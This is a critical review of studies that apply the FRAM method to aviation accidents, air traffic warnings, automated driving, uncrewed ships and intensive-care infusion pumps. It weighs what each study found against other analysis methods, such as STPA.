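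A ward nurse might pause a restless patient's sensors so that he can sleep, but not tell an interviewer sent by her manager. The analyst could compare what nurses say with the system's log of pauses. The analyst would learn more if the hospital first promised not to use the log against anyone, because nurses who expect punishment would find another way to silence the alarm.

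## What has FRAM found in cockpits and air traffic management?

Researchers can find out what people did more easily in aviation than on a hospital ward, because recorders run in cockpits and control centres whether or not anyone plans to study the flight. Hollnagel and his colleagues applied FRAM to air accidents early on, and others have since applied it to cockpits and to new equipment for controllers. These studies show clearly how one person's task depends on another's. They found few causes that official investigators had missed, and the automation they covered followed rules that engineers had written.

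### A worn nut and a lost radio beam

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*. A long screw that turns in a nut in the tail helps control the aircraft's pitch, and the nut's threads had worn away. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication.

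Woltjer and Hollnagel (2007) applied each step of FRAM to this case in *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident*. They argued that variability in design, certification, maintenance, safety culture, economic factors and human performance had resonated. For example, the airline had lengthened the intervals between lubrications and between checks for wear. A poor lubrication job could then do more damage before the next one, and the damage could grow for longer before a check found it. A manager who considered each extension separately could have found both acceptable.

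But the NTSB had already examined both intervals, along with the design and certification of the tail mechanism, the airline's maintenance programme and the regulator's oversight. *Alaska Airlines Flight 261*, an analysis based on the psychologist James Reason's theory of organisational accidents, also identifies economic and organisational causes without using FRAM. The crash fits poorly with FRAM's principle that success and failure have the same source, because a nut holds while its threads are thick enough and fails when they are not. Leveson's brakes are another counterexample. Woltjer and Hollnagel also call the safety culture "negligent" and the maintenance "inadequate", using the vocabulary of failure that FRAM was supposed to replace.

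*Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis* (Herrera and Woltjer, 2009) examines a serious incident in which nobody was hurt. On 9 February 2003, a Norwegian Air Shuttle Boeing 737 was approaching Oslo's Gardermoen airport in dense cloud. Its runway had closed for sweeping, so controllers moved it to another at short notice. The approach controller then asked the crew to change to the tower's radio frequency. They acknowledged the request but did not change frequency for 86 seconds.

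The glide slope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down at the right angle, failed nineteen seconds after the request. The tower warned crews on its own frequency, which this crew had not yet joined. About half a minute after the beam failed, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots continued by hand, at one point descending at 2,200 feet a minute. The aircraft got as low as 460 feet above the ground, 1,100 feet lower than it should have been. The crew had not noticed how low they were, and broke off the landing because they were still in cloud and drifting to one side.

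Herrera and Woltjer analysed the incident with both Sequentially Timed Events Plotting (STEP) and FRAM. In a STEP diagram, each person or machine has a row, its actions are placed along a time line, and arrows link the actions. Herrera and Woltjer marked three safety problems on theirs: the crew and the tower were not in contact, the pilots had swapped roles without coordinating, and the pilots did not know they were low. Their FRAM model had 19 functions, of which the crew performed ten, air traffic control four, the aircraft's electronics three and other aircraft two.

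The most useful part of the FRAM analysis is an instantiation covering fifty seconds of the approach. Being on the tower's frequency was a precondition for hearing its warning, and the late frequency change meant the crew didn't meet it. The beam was a precondition for the autopilot, so the beam's failure disabled the autopilot. The crew therefore lost the autopilot at about the same time as they missed the warning that would have explained why.

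The researchers learned some of the reasons from interviews. Pilots had formal operational limits relevant to a late runway change, but tower controllers had none. The slow frequency change made more sense once the researchers knew how captains and less experienced co-pilots usually work together. Herrera and Woltjer proposed that the tower should contact the approach controller whenever an expected flight fails to report, and that pilots and controllers should train together. Neither proposal was among the official investigators' five recommendations.

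This is a real gain, though it may not come from FRAM alone. Herrera and Woltjer built the STEP diagram from the official report, which contained little about variability, so they had to interview pilots and controllers to complete the FRAM model. Fifty people took part in interviews and workshops. An investigator who had asked the same people the same questions might have added the answers to a STEP diagram. Herrera and Woltjer would reply that FRAM requires investigators to ask these questions, because they must rate eleven working conditions for each function. An STPA analyst would probably also have proposed the tower's call, because the tower sent a warning and had no feedback on who had received it. Herrera and Woltjer say that researchers would have to analyse several more incidents before generalising.

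### Two aircraft at 37,000 feet

On 29 September 2006, a business jet on its delivery flight collided with an oncoming Gol Boeing 737 over the Amazon. The business jet landed safely, but all 154 people on the Boeing died. *Normal people in normal organizations* (Carvalho and Gomes, 2008) reconstructed what the controllers saw and did.

The jet's flight plan had it descend from 37,000 to 36,000 feet at Brasília, because northbound traffic beyond the city used different levels from southbound traffic. The controller who cleared it for take-off mentioned only 37,000 feet and the destination. The crew followed that clearance. One of the pilots said later that clearances differ from flight plans "all the time" and that a pilot has to fly the clearance.

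As the jet passed Brasília at 15:55, the controllers' display changed automatically to the planned 36,000 feet, although nobody had told the crew to descend. At 16:02 the jet's transponder, which reports an aircraft's altitude, stopped replying. Investigators found no technical fault in it, and nothing on the voice recorder suggested that the pilots had switched it off on purpose. The cockpit shows when the transponder is on standby, but the Irish Aviation Authority had warned a year earlier that busy pilots might not notice.

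The controllers still had a height estimate from a second radar, but it was erratic. At one point it put the jet at 33,400 feet, and ten seconds later at 37,200. The controller on duty knew this radar was inaccurate, so he relied on the planned altitude instead. At 16:17 he told his relief that the jet was at 36,000 feet. His assistant, though unsure, told the next control centre the same. The relief controller had misgivings and began calling the jet at 16:26. The crew began calling at 16:48 and made 19 attempts before the collision. The radio equipment worked, but the two sides were mostly on different frequencies. When a call got through at 16:53, the crew missed some digits of the frequency they should change to. The aircraft collided three minutes later.

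Most of these adjustments would be sensible on another day. It is reasonable to distrust an erratic reading, and aircraft usually follow their flight plans. The harm came when the first controller passed on his assumption that the jet was at 36,000 feet, because the controller who relieved him received the altitude without the reasons for believing it.

de Carvalho (2011), in *The use of Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in a mid-air collision*, concluded that pilots, controllers, supervisors and equipment could not "close the control loops" of monitoring the flight, even though nothing had failed catastrophically. To close the loop, somebody would have had to compare the jet's actual altitude with the intended one and correct it. Leveson would describe the accident in nearly the same way, since the controllers' model of the process was wrong and the feedback that could have corrected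 it had gone. On this case FRAM and control theory agree about the mechanism.

FRAM's contribution here is easier to see next to a list of failures. Carvalho and Gomes begin with one: the crew did not follow the flight plan, the clearance was incomplete, the collision-avoidance system was off, the controllers did not act, and there were radar and radio problems. The collision-avoidance system and the controllers' altitude display both depended on the jet's transponder, but the list makes them look like separate safeguards. When the transponder stopped replying, the controllers lost the jet's altitude and the Boeing's system could not detect the jet.

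The weak point is the claim that all this was normal. The assistant controller said he considered the incomplete radar data a normal situation, but people involved in an accident that killed 154 have strong reasons to describe their conduct that way. SKYbrary's *B738 / E135, en-route, Mato Grosso Brazil, 2006* gives a more critical account, in which controllers assumed the jet had descended and did not confirm it. Deciding between the two would require knowing how often transponder data disappeared on ordinary days and what controllers usually did about it.

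MITRE's *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability with Safety II* (2024) suggests one way of getting such information. MITRE, a US research organisation, studied runway incursions, the events that Patriarca and colleagues had scored from experts' estimates. Its analysts examined what people write in safety reports when a safeguard weakens, to find gaps between work-as-imagined and work-as-done before an accident happens. Safety reports provide many more cases than a single investigation, but they leave out adjustments that people thought too ordinary to mention.

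Other FRAM studies of accidents include *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the functional resonance accident model* (Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues, 2008) and a study of the 2007 TAM accident at São Paulo, in which Quintino, Reiser and colleagues traced how the handling of the thrust levers, the brakes and a poor runway interacted. *FRAM for systemic accident analysis* (Patriarca, Del Pinto and colleagues, 2018) uses a matrix instead of the diagram for an air traffic case. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, now has its own guidance on the method (ICAO, 2024). This makes investigators more likely to use FRAM, but it is not evidence that FRAM finds more than their existing methods.

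### An altitude warning joins the controllers' work

Unlike the accident studies, which start from a known outcome, *Resilience Engineering Approach to Safety Assessment* (Macchi, Hollnagel and Leonhard, 2009) assesses what could happen. Germany's air traffic control company, DFS, was introducing a Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low or is leaving its approach path. DFS required that the software normally run in the background without disturbing the controllers' work.

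The researchers added the new system to their existing FRAM model of what controllers do, which brought the model to 21 functions. Twelve were air traffic functions, such as monitoring traffic and issuing clearances, and five were organisational, such as managing training. The other four were for the warning system. In one, software generates the alert. In the other three, people decide whether alerts reach the controllers' screens, in which parts of the airspace to suppress them, and for which aircraft codes. The system was meant to stay in the background, but it gave people three new tasks. Each can stop a correct alert from reaching anyone, and an engineer who checked only whether the software detects low aircraft would miss all three.

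Macchi and colleagues then worked through a landing approach at Stuttgart with pencil and paper, using interviews and observation at the control centre in Langen. Someone has set the alert transmission imprecisely, which does no harm as long as no alert is needed. The controller then clears the first of two approaching aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet slightly too early. The aircraft gets into a dangerous position and the software generates an alert, but it does not appear on the screen, so the controller notices the danger later than he would have with the alert.

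To calculate how variability spreads, they proposed that the quality of a function's output is the median quality of what it receives. In their example, the monitoring function receives one item that is on time, one that is too early and one that is imprecise but on time. None of the three is late, so the rule does not explain why the monitoring is late. They base that conclusion on their own judgement that a controller without an alert will take longer, which is reasonable but needs no calculation.

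A larger problem with the finding is that the scenario shows how DFS could lose the benefit of the warning, not how the warning could make things worse. A controller whose alert does not appear is in the same position as one who never had the system. The warning would do harm if controllers came to rely on it and watched low aircraft less closely. The analysis does not include that change, although a FRAM study of new equipment would be expected to examine how controllers adjust to it.

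Macchi and colleagues also assumed that the technology works properly and that organisational functions are stable. They presented the case as a simplified example, and such assumptions kept it small enough to do by hand. A model checker, which other researchers have used on FRAM models of air traffic, could have tried more combinations. But a model in which the technology always works leaves out the main reason people suppress alerts in a piece of airspace, which is that too many of the alerts there are false.

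### Instruments and crew sharing a task

Adriansen, Patriarca and colleagues, in *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, modelled one phase of flight in the cockpit of a DC-9, an airliner designed in the 1960s. They followed information as it passed between the pilots and the instruments and changed form, for example from a spoken number to a position on a dial. They gave the aircraft's systems and artefacts their own functions, just as they did the pilots, whereas many analysts treat an instrument as a channel that carries information to the pilot.

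The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had described this kind of sharing in 1995, using the speeds a crew needs for landing. In FRAM terms his example might look like this:

| Function | Performed by | Output |
|---|---|---|
| To work out the landing weight | Crew | A weight |
| To find the speeds for that weight | Crew, with printed cards | A few numbers |
| To mark the speeds on the dial | Each pilot | Small markers around the rim |
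| To show the current speed | Airspeed indicator | The position of a needle |
| To compare needle and marker | Pilots | A correction, if they need one |

Once the markers are in place, pilots don't have to remember the numbers or subtract while landing, because they can see at a glance whether the needle is near the marker. This damps the variability of a tired pilot's memory, whereas Macchi and colleagues held that technical functions cannot damp variability. Perhaps both views are right in a sense, since the pilot still makes the corrections but makes them more reliably with the marked dial.

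The model also shows which errors a cross-check can catch. If one pilot misplaces a marker, the other can see that the two dials differ, but if the weight is wrong, both pilots set the same wrong speed and the dials agree. A model of only the two pilots' minds, or only the instruments, could easily miss this difference. Still, the model describes how the work fits together in one phase of flight in one old aircraft, and it cannot show how often that work goes wrong.

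In a more recent simulator study, *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, published in March 2026, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues observed 22 airline crews dealing with surprises such as a bird strike and an autopilot that stopped following the selected heading. They used Hollnagel's models of control, including the four control modes, rather than FRAM. Industry experts separately scored each crew on the actions the experts considered desirable.

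The crew that handled the damaged engines best scored 71%. They alternated between assessing and acting, then summed up their situation. One of the two lowest-scoring crews, at 29%, discussed the engines at length and hardly acted. In general, crews scored higher when they moved often between the immediate task and larger questions, such as whether to land at another airport. The link between control mode and score is probably weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared only nine of the first twelve crews, chosen from the upper and lower ends of the scores, and leaving out the middle makes a pattern look stronger. Two crews that both scored 57% were in different modes.

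The autopilot fault affected crews differently depending on how they were sharing the flying with the autopilot. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off, so the fault hardly affected them. One of these crews later switched the autopilot back on to reduce the workload. Two of the crews that encountered the fault switched the autopilot off and never reconsidered that decision. An analyst using FRAM on this flight would need more than one instantiation, because the pilots and the autopilot exchange functions during it.

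### From written rules to learned systems

None of these studies analysed a learned system. The altitude warning, the transponder and the autopilot all followed rules that engineers could state, even when crews or controllers did not understand what the equipment was doing. The findings about couplings should carry over to AI assistants for pilots and controllers, because people will also need to switch on, limit and maintain an assistant, and several safeguards may depend on one source of data. The findings about variability carry over much less well, because the researchers mostly assumed that the technology had none.

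Suppose DFS replaced the warning's prediction rules with a model trained on past flights. At an airport with 100,000 approaches a year, ten of them dangerously low, the model detects nine of the ten and gives a false alert on 0.5% of the others. Controllers would get about 500 false alerts and nine correct ones. If 400 of the false alerts came from one valley, they would have good reason to suppress alerts there. But if three of the dangerous approaches cross that valley, suppression could remove up to three of the nine correct alerts. Staff could also suppress alerts from written rules, but they would be able to find the rule that the valley triggers and change it. After an update, a learned model might give its false alerts over another valley while alerts over the first are still suppressed.

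The collision over Brazil suggests a different difficulty. An assistant could have filled in the jet's missing altitude with an estimate learned from earlier flights. Most of those flights had followed their plans, so the estimate would probably have been the planned 36,000 feet. The controller's guess was based on the same pattern, so the assistant would have seemed to confirm it. To help, the assistant would have had to show that its altitude was a guess or prompt the controller to ask the crew.

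Pilots may also find a learned assistant's mistakes harder to notice than the autopilot's. In the simulator, crews could see that the aircraft was not turning to the heading they had selected. If an assistant recommended the wrong airport for a damaged aircraft, crews would see no such mismatch and would have to work out the right airport themselves to discover the error. Similar simulator sessions could test whether crews do this, if the assistant is wrong in some of them.

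## What has FRAM found in automated driving and autonomous shipping?

Researchers have used FRAM to think ahead about a car that overtakes by itself, a car that hands control back to a distracted driver, and a ship that arrives at a port without a crew. They had no accident reports or recordings of such operations, so they relied heavily on estimates and expert opinion. The models are good at showing which tasks depend on each other. The researchers' advice to keep people involved is plausible, but part of it is based on how well experts thought automation worked around 2020.

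### Why test miles are not enough

Niklas Grabbe and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich argue that drivers prevent crashes as well as cause them. Supporters of automated driving ignore this when they say, as they often do, that human error causes about 90% of crashes, so removing the driver would prevent most of them. Suppose drivers cause 90 crashes a year and avoid 900 others by reacting to someone else's mistake or a bad road. Automated cars that never caused a crash but avoided only 90% of those 900 would still have 90 crashes a year. Accident records can't show whether this would happen, because they don't include the crashes that drivers avoided.

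The group's *Safety of automated driving* (2020) argues that current approval methods cannot prove an automated car safe, a problem that Winner had called the "approval trap". Part of the problem is the distance a car would have to cover in testing. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an automated car would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before its maker could be 95% confident that it had a lower rate. A car with the human rate would get that far by luck about 5% of the time. A major software update would put the result in doubt again. Grabbe (2024), in *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, cites a combined total of 1.1 million miles for twelve manufacturers' tests in California between 2014 and 2017.

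The group argues that failure analysis does not fill this gap either, because drivers on a road respond to each other within seconds, and their combined behaviour can be dangerous even when each driver behaves acceptably. The group reviewed the main methods for analysing whole systems and recommended FRAM for the start of development, to guide the design and to find the functions that most need testing.

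This use is more modest than the name "approval trap" suggests. If a car often fails to detect oncoming traffic, its maker can stop testing and fix it, but passing every test derived from the FRAM model would still leave its crash rate unknown.

### Overtaking in 285 functions

The group's fullest application of FRAM is *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*. In its scenario, a driver in a hurry is behind a car doing 80 km/h on a straight, dry country road with a limit of 100 km/h. Another car follows, and traffic is approaching at 100 km/h. The researchers chose overtaking because 58% of Germany's fatal accidents in 2018 happened on rural roads, where overtaking causes the largest share of collisions with oncoming vehicles. They compared a human driver with an SAE Level 4 automated car, which drives itself under defined conditions without relying on anyone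 to take over. People drove the other cars in both cases.

The researchers used a published task analysis of driving as their account of work-as-imagined. Ten people then drove the scenario in a simulator, taking the place of each of the four drivers in turn. Participants thought aloud on one run, and on another the researchers stopped the simulation five times to ask what they would do next. Two researchers separately merged the task analysis with these observations and reconciled their versions.

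Seven human-factors experts reviewed the model. The planned workshop format proved inefficient, so the researchers held three separate meetings of two and a half hours and a joint one of two hours. They revised the model until the experts agreed that it captured the essentials, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a check against new data would be.

The finished model has 285 functions and 799 couplings and is the same for the human and the automated driver. The researchers assumed that both must carry out the same functions and differ only in how much their outputs vary. This makes the two directly comparable, but it leaves out anything that only an automated car must do, such as recognising when conditions fall outside those it was designed for.

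To measure human variability, the researchers had 30 people drive each of the four cars three times while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. This worked for actions such as keeping in lane, where "too late" meant the car had already left the lane, but for few of the functions that involve seeing or judging. The researchers therefore relied on interviews for most functions, asking a second group of 30 people to estimate what percentage of the time they were early, on time or late, and how precise they were.

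Little public data existed on how automated cars perform. Twelve experts, most from German carmakers and their suppliers, chose the timing and precision they thought most likely for each function. Each function had six raters, and the researchers turned their votes into percentages.

The two sets of percentages measure different things. If five experts choose "on time" and one chooses "too late", the model treats the automated car as late 17% of the time, although the vote shows only that one expert in six expected it to be late. All six might reasonably choose "on time" for a function that is late three times in ten. The human figures also have a weakness, because they rely on self-ratings and drivers cannot report what they failed to notice. This may partly explain why no perceptual function came out as a risk for human drivers.

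### What people and automation each do well

The researchers ranked the functions by how much variability they receive and pass on, weighted by their place in the network. This gave 23 risk functions for the human driver and 22 for the automated one. About ten are on both lists, including merging back and judging whether it is safe to overtake. The human driver's risk functions are mostly actions, such as keeping a safe distance, while the automated car's mostly involve perception and judgment.

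When a human driver's distance from the car in front varies, nine of the twelve couplings that carry this variability lead to the driver behind, who can damp it by leaving more room. When the automated car's observation of oncoming traffic varies, all eleven couplings lead to the car's own functions, and several of those feed the judgement whether to overtake. No other road user receives that output directly, so any damping has to happen inside the car.

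The clearest sign of useful human flexibility is in that same judgement. In the human version of the model, the function receives a relatively large amount of variability and passes on very little. The automated car is steadier at holding its speed and its distance, which are often contributing factors in crashes. By stage, the comparison came out like this:

| Stage | Who varied less | Who should perform most functions |
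|---|---|---|
| Following the slower car | Human, by a wide margin | Human |
| Pulling out | Automation, slightly | Automation |
| Passing | Human | Human |
| Merging back | Automation, slightly | Automation |
| Settling into the lane | Automation, slightly | Automation (all of them) |

In the final division, the researchers assigned each function to the driver, the car or both. The driver would decide to overtake and carry out the pass, and the car would follow, take up position and complete the manoeuvre. The two would perform 12% of the functions together. Across most of the manoeuvre, the driver would do more of the watching and judging, and the car would do more of the steering and speed control.

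The researchers call this a joint cognitive system, yet they base the division on Fitts's principle of giving each task to the better performer. Hollnagel and Woods had rejected that principle, and this case shows why. A car travelling at 100 km/h gains about 5.6 metres a second on one travelling at 80 km/h, so it needs about eleven seconds to gain 60 metres. Around those eleven seconds, most of the work would go from the driver to the car, back to the driver, and to the car again.

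The researchers recognized much of this themselves. They warn that information may get lost between driver and car, that untrained drivers might be confused, and that sharing the work creates new functions missing from the model. People also adapt, for example by driving faster when they get better brakes. The researchers would therefore recalculate the model for the new division of work, and would prefer automation whose share of the work changes with the situation. They did not test the division with drivers.

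The researchers compared the results with accident statistics. The passing stage, which had the highest variability, accounts for 48% of overtaking accidents. The most common cause of fatal overtaking accidents on rural roads is overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42%), and the third most common is an error in merging back (14%). The model identifies both as functions in which drivers seldom err but errors have serious consequences. It does not identify the second most common cause, overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear (19%). This is mild support, since most drivers could have named oncoming traffic and merging without a model. The researchers also chose the network weights themselves and say that these still need empirical validation.

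An STPA analyst would probably have found the main hazards too. Toda and colleagues' analysis of a lane change, for example, already listed a car that overestimates a gap. The finding that automated cars see and judge less reliably than they steer came from experts' ratings and didn't depend on the FRAM model. FRAM contributed the map of who has to absorb whose variability. An STPA diagram could include the driver behind, but the method gives an analyst less reason to include that driver because nobody in the overtaking car controls them.

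The ratings describe the systems that experts knew in 2021 and expected soon afterwards. Grabbe reports that Waymo was by then carrying passengers in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco without a safety driver. The mileage from these trips has weakened the statistical argument of 2020 for these cities. The argument has weakened less for overtaking on country roads, where cars travel faster and a human driver may be coming the other way. Repeating the study with recorded data from current cars would show whether seeing and judging are still the weak points.

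### Handing control back in an emergency

At SAE's Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives but a person must take over when prompted. Most researchers had studied how many seconds people need to take over. Hirose thought the answer depended too much on the situation. He and his supervisor, Tetsuo Sawaragi, used the FRAM simulation that adjusts working conditions and failure probabilities in rounds. Their model does not include distances or times in seconds.

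The model has nine functions, including paying attention to traffic, paying attention to the car's display, understanding the situation, planning the next action and taking evasive action. At the start, all conditions are ideal, the car is driving, and the driver is reading or using a phone, so the two attention functions are switched off. Then the score for available time drops from 100 to 0. Some rounds later the car issues an alert, and the driver takes over after that.

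The researchers varied the timing and tried three kinds of alert, based on a theory that people first notice things, then understand them, then anticipate what will happen.

| What the alert does | If it comes early | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Draws attention to the road and the display | All functions recover quickly | They recover, though sometimes slowly |
| Explains what is wrong | All functions recover quickly | They do not recover |
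| Tells the driver what to do | All functions recover quickly | They do not recover |

In the quick recoveries, for example, the alert came in round 1 and the driver took over in round 5. With a late alert of the first kind, the disturbance could last until about round 80. In a further run where the driver never took over, the disturbance faded within 60 rounds if the alert had drawn attention to the road, but lasted until about round 700 if it had only explained the problem.

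Hirose and Sawaragi conclude that drivers must stay involved even while the car is driving itself, and that an alert should first make them notice that something is wrong. They doubt that Level 3 is feasible as defined, because the definition allows drivers to do something else until the car alerts them to take over. They acknowledge that staying involved is hard, since even pilots and nuclear plant operators struggle to keep watching a system that seldom requires them to act. One remedy they suggest is a simple display that lets drivers sense whether all is well, without much detail.

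The finding about early alerts is unsurprising, as they say themselves. The difference between the kinds of alert is more interesting, but it follows largely from how they drew the model. In the model, an alert that explains the problem activates the understanding function directly and leaves the two attention functions off, so the simulated driver tries to understand a road he isn't looking at. A real driver who hears "roadworks ahead" would probably look up, because one alert can both attract attention and explain the problem.

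One result is also a reason to be cautious about the numbers. After a late alert, a driver who took over near the peak of the disturbance recovered faster than one who took over sooner. The researchers suggest that instability can help a system recover. The faster recovery could equally be a product of their formulas, and the study had no drivers to check it against.

In Leveson's terms, a driver reading a book is a controller who gets no feedback, has an outdated model of the road, and receives a command too late. STPA would lead to the same advice. The claim about what an alert should do first is new, and a driving simulator could test it by giving the same late warning in each of the three forms.

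According to Grabbe, Honda and Mercedes have since put the first Level 3 cars on sale, in 2021 and 2022, for use in motorway traffic jams. At such low speeds, a driver usually has more time to take over than in the simulated emergency. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but remote operators monitor them and can intervene from a control room, as shipping companies plan to do with ships.

### A ship with nobody on board

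The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with decision support to one that makes all its own decisions. Several researchers find the word "autonomous" misleading, because in most current plans people would supervise the ships from shore.

Most FRAM studies of shipping are about conventional ships. Besides de Vries's work on pilots and the operators who assist them, Patriarca and Bergström (2017) modelled mooring at the quay. Smith and colleagues (2018) examined Arctic navigation and the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez, and Praetorius and colleagues (2011) re-analysed the loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. On a ship without a crew, somebody would still have to do the work these studies describe, or the ship would have to operate without it.

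Maritime researchers have also used FRAM to model a future port approach, in which a ship has crossed the Atlantic without a crew and is nearing a major European port. In the first of three group interviews, seven experts from northern European shipping and universities developed the scenario. In the other two, participants discussed which functions the scenario would require on shore and who would perform them. The model is therefore based on the expectations of people who know conventional ships.

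Today the captain is responsible for the ship and often has a pilot on board who knows the port. A vessel traffic service on shore watches all the ships in the area but cannot steer them. It broadcasts information on open radio channels, so every crew can hear the same information. The researchers assumed that this service would continue in the future port but would reach the uncrewed ship only through a shore control centre. They also assumed that a pilot and a small crew would board for the last stretch.

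The function with the most couplings was the shore centre's communication of navigation updates. The centre needs the traffic service's overview of the port to steer the ship, and the traffic service needs the centre to report what the ship is doing. But the centre would probably have no duty to share this, and shipping companies would probably run such centres themselves to protect trade secrets. An overloaded operator might also stop reporting. The traffic service could then lose track of a ship even if each organisation was doing its own job properly.

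The researchers looked most closely at the handover of control to the crew. The crew must test the equipment, check the voyage plan and take up their positions while the ship keeps moving. Until they finish, the officer on shore remains responsible, and the crew's questions to the traffic service have to go through the centre. Suppose the ship is ten nautical miles from the harbour entrance and travelling at ten knots, which leaves an hour. If boarding takes 25 minutes and the checks another 25, the crew have ten minutes to spare. If a swell delayed boarding by 15 minutes, they would be five minutes short and would have to shorten the checks or ask for the ship to slow down.

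The researchers expect crews to shorten the checks and assume that all is well, another example of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Crews could do this when there is a fault that nobody has detected from shore. Boarding earlier would create slack, but it costs more, and sea conditions may prevent it.

Besides steering, a pilot represents the coastal state and can see whether a ship and its crew are fit to enter port. On an uncrewed ship, the pilot could check the ship only after climbing aboard, which is dangerous with no crew to help. A planner who replaced the pilot's steering with remote control could easily forget the inspection, just as a model of the night ward can leave out the nurse's concern when sensors take over the readings.

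### One operator, several ships

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects one shore operator to oversee several ships on the open ocean and seldom intervene, and so to lose both skill and "ship sense". An officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll and hear the engine change, but a shore operator has only the information from sensors and alarms.

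When one operator watches several ships, the ships also become coupled, although they may be hundreds of miles apart. Suppose an operator watches six ships, and each needs half an hour of attention once a day at a random time. While the operator is helping one ship, there is about a one in ten chance that another will start to need help. Bad weather over the whole route would raise that chance, since the ships would then need help for the same reason. A FRAM model of a single ship, such as the one for the port approach, cannot show this coupling. An analyst would have to model the operator's attention as a resource that all six ships share.

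Analysts who study control also examine the shore centre. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a European Maritime Safety Agency tool that treats the centre as a supervisory unit. In 19 steps, analysts describe the ship's missions and control functions, then ask how to limit the consequences if a function fails. A recent STPA study of a remotely controlled ship found that distraction and inadequate training could lead its operator to make poor decisions. A team using either method could also identify a late handover to the boarding crew.

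STPA analysts might be slower to notice the missing duty to share information. Neither the traffic service nor the shore centre commands the other, so an analyst who begins by listing commands has no line between them to examine. In the FRAM model each uses the other's output, and the researchers could see the resulting loop on the diagram. STPA analysts can add such exchanges as feedback if they think to. *Assessment of resilience in a maritime autonomous transport system* proposes that planners assess, before and during an operation, how people and technology will interact. For the port, that would include deciding what the shore centre has to report when its operator is busiest.

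## What has FRAM found in clinical decision support and health AI?

Researchers have used FRAM to prepare for an infusion pump that would decide a patient's drug dose itself, which intensive care units do not have yet. Their model shows clearly how nurses adjust infusion work today, and it points to adjustments that the pump could disrupt. It can't show how clinicians behave when an AI adviser is wrong, but other researchers have tested this in a simulated ward. There is less evidence on these questions from working hospitals.

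### A pump that sets its own rate

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found errors in giving drugs to be five times more likely with intravenous doses than with others. A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information before starting an insulin infusion by hand, including the patient's identity, the prescription and the contents of the syringe. A nurse who made a slip on one item in a thousand would make at least one slip in about 7% of infusions.

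Clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital, the NHS's digital agency and a human-factors consultancy worked together on how anyone could assure the safety of a pump that took over this work. A University of York programme funded them. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, they used four scenarios at different levels of automation and autonomy. Sujan and colleagues describe three, all for a 68-year-old diabetic patient with sepsis who needs insulin:

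| | Checks before the infusion | Insulin rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The nurse does them by hand | The nurse adjusts it after blood tests, following a protocol |
| Automated | The pump reads barcodes, then programs itself | The pump follows the protocol and calls the nurse if, say, the patient's steroids make it likely to fail |
| Autonomous | The pump reads barcodes, then programs itself | The pump measures blood sugar continuously and learns how this patient responds, within set limits |

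Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, place infusion pumps on an automation scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the scale for cars. Today's smart pumps, which can check the drug and the patient's identity, are at level 2, while a pump that learns is at level 5.

### Infusion work in 38 functions

Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, modelled this work in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands, where one nurse usually looks after one patient. The project team met roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019. The members with backgrounds in intensive care nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia worked on the unit. They walked their colleagues through the process twice and demonstrated the pumps.

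The FRAM model has 38 functions in seven areas. Ordering, giving and double-checking drugs varied a lot, but preparing them varied little because the unit buys its high-risk infusions ready-made.

A doctor should write a full prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, the doctor may order the drug aloud and write the prescription afterwards. When a continuous infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free to renew the order, the nurse may keep it going and get the order later. Each adjustment adds a function, because someone has to remember to obtain the paperwork.

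A very sick patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with too few lines into the body to run them all, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses decide which infusion goes first. They may run a short infusion before a more critical one, or run one faster than normal to free its line. They may also use an access site that shows early signs of infection if waiting for a new one would delay an urgent drug.

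The unit requires a second nurse to check each infusion, but it also expects nurses not to leave their own patients. As a result, some infusions get a full independent check, while others get a quick confirmation, a check after the drug has started, or no check at all. The two nurses decide how thoroughly to check largely by how uneasy they feel. A nurse giving an unfamiliar drug may ask for a thorough check, and a colleague who thinks she looks stressed may insist on one.

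Furniss and colleagues chose not to classify this variability as good or bad, because they thought judging it early would hide the reasons for it. For example, a quick check may look careless even though it spares another patient an interruption. This approach helps to explain the work, but a hospital deciding how often nurses may use an inflamed access site also needs to know how many of those patients develop infections, which the model does not include.

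The study covered one unit, and a single nurse was the clinician most closely involved in the analysis. Furniss and colleagues say they could have consulted more people to gather data and to validate the model. They describe the variability one function at a time, without following a particular shift through the model to look for resonance.

### What the pump could disturb

The clearest warning in the study concerns orders. Procedures require a prescription first, so a designer who worked from procedures might build a pump that refuses to start without one. Furniss and colleagues say this could be disastrous for a patient who needs a drug immediately. They left the detailed effects of new technology to later work, but their model suggests others:

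| What nurses do now | What an automated or autonomous pump could do |
|---|---|
| Give an urgent drug on a spoken order | Refuse to start, because there is no prescription to match |
| Keep an infusion going until a doctor renews the order | Stop when the order expires |
| Run a short infusion faster to free a line | Block the higher rate, or hold the line for its own drug |
| Vary the second check with the risk | Check every infusion equally well, but give the second nurse no reason to come to the bed |

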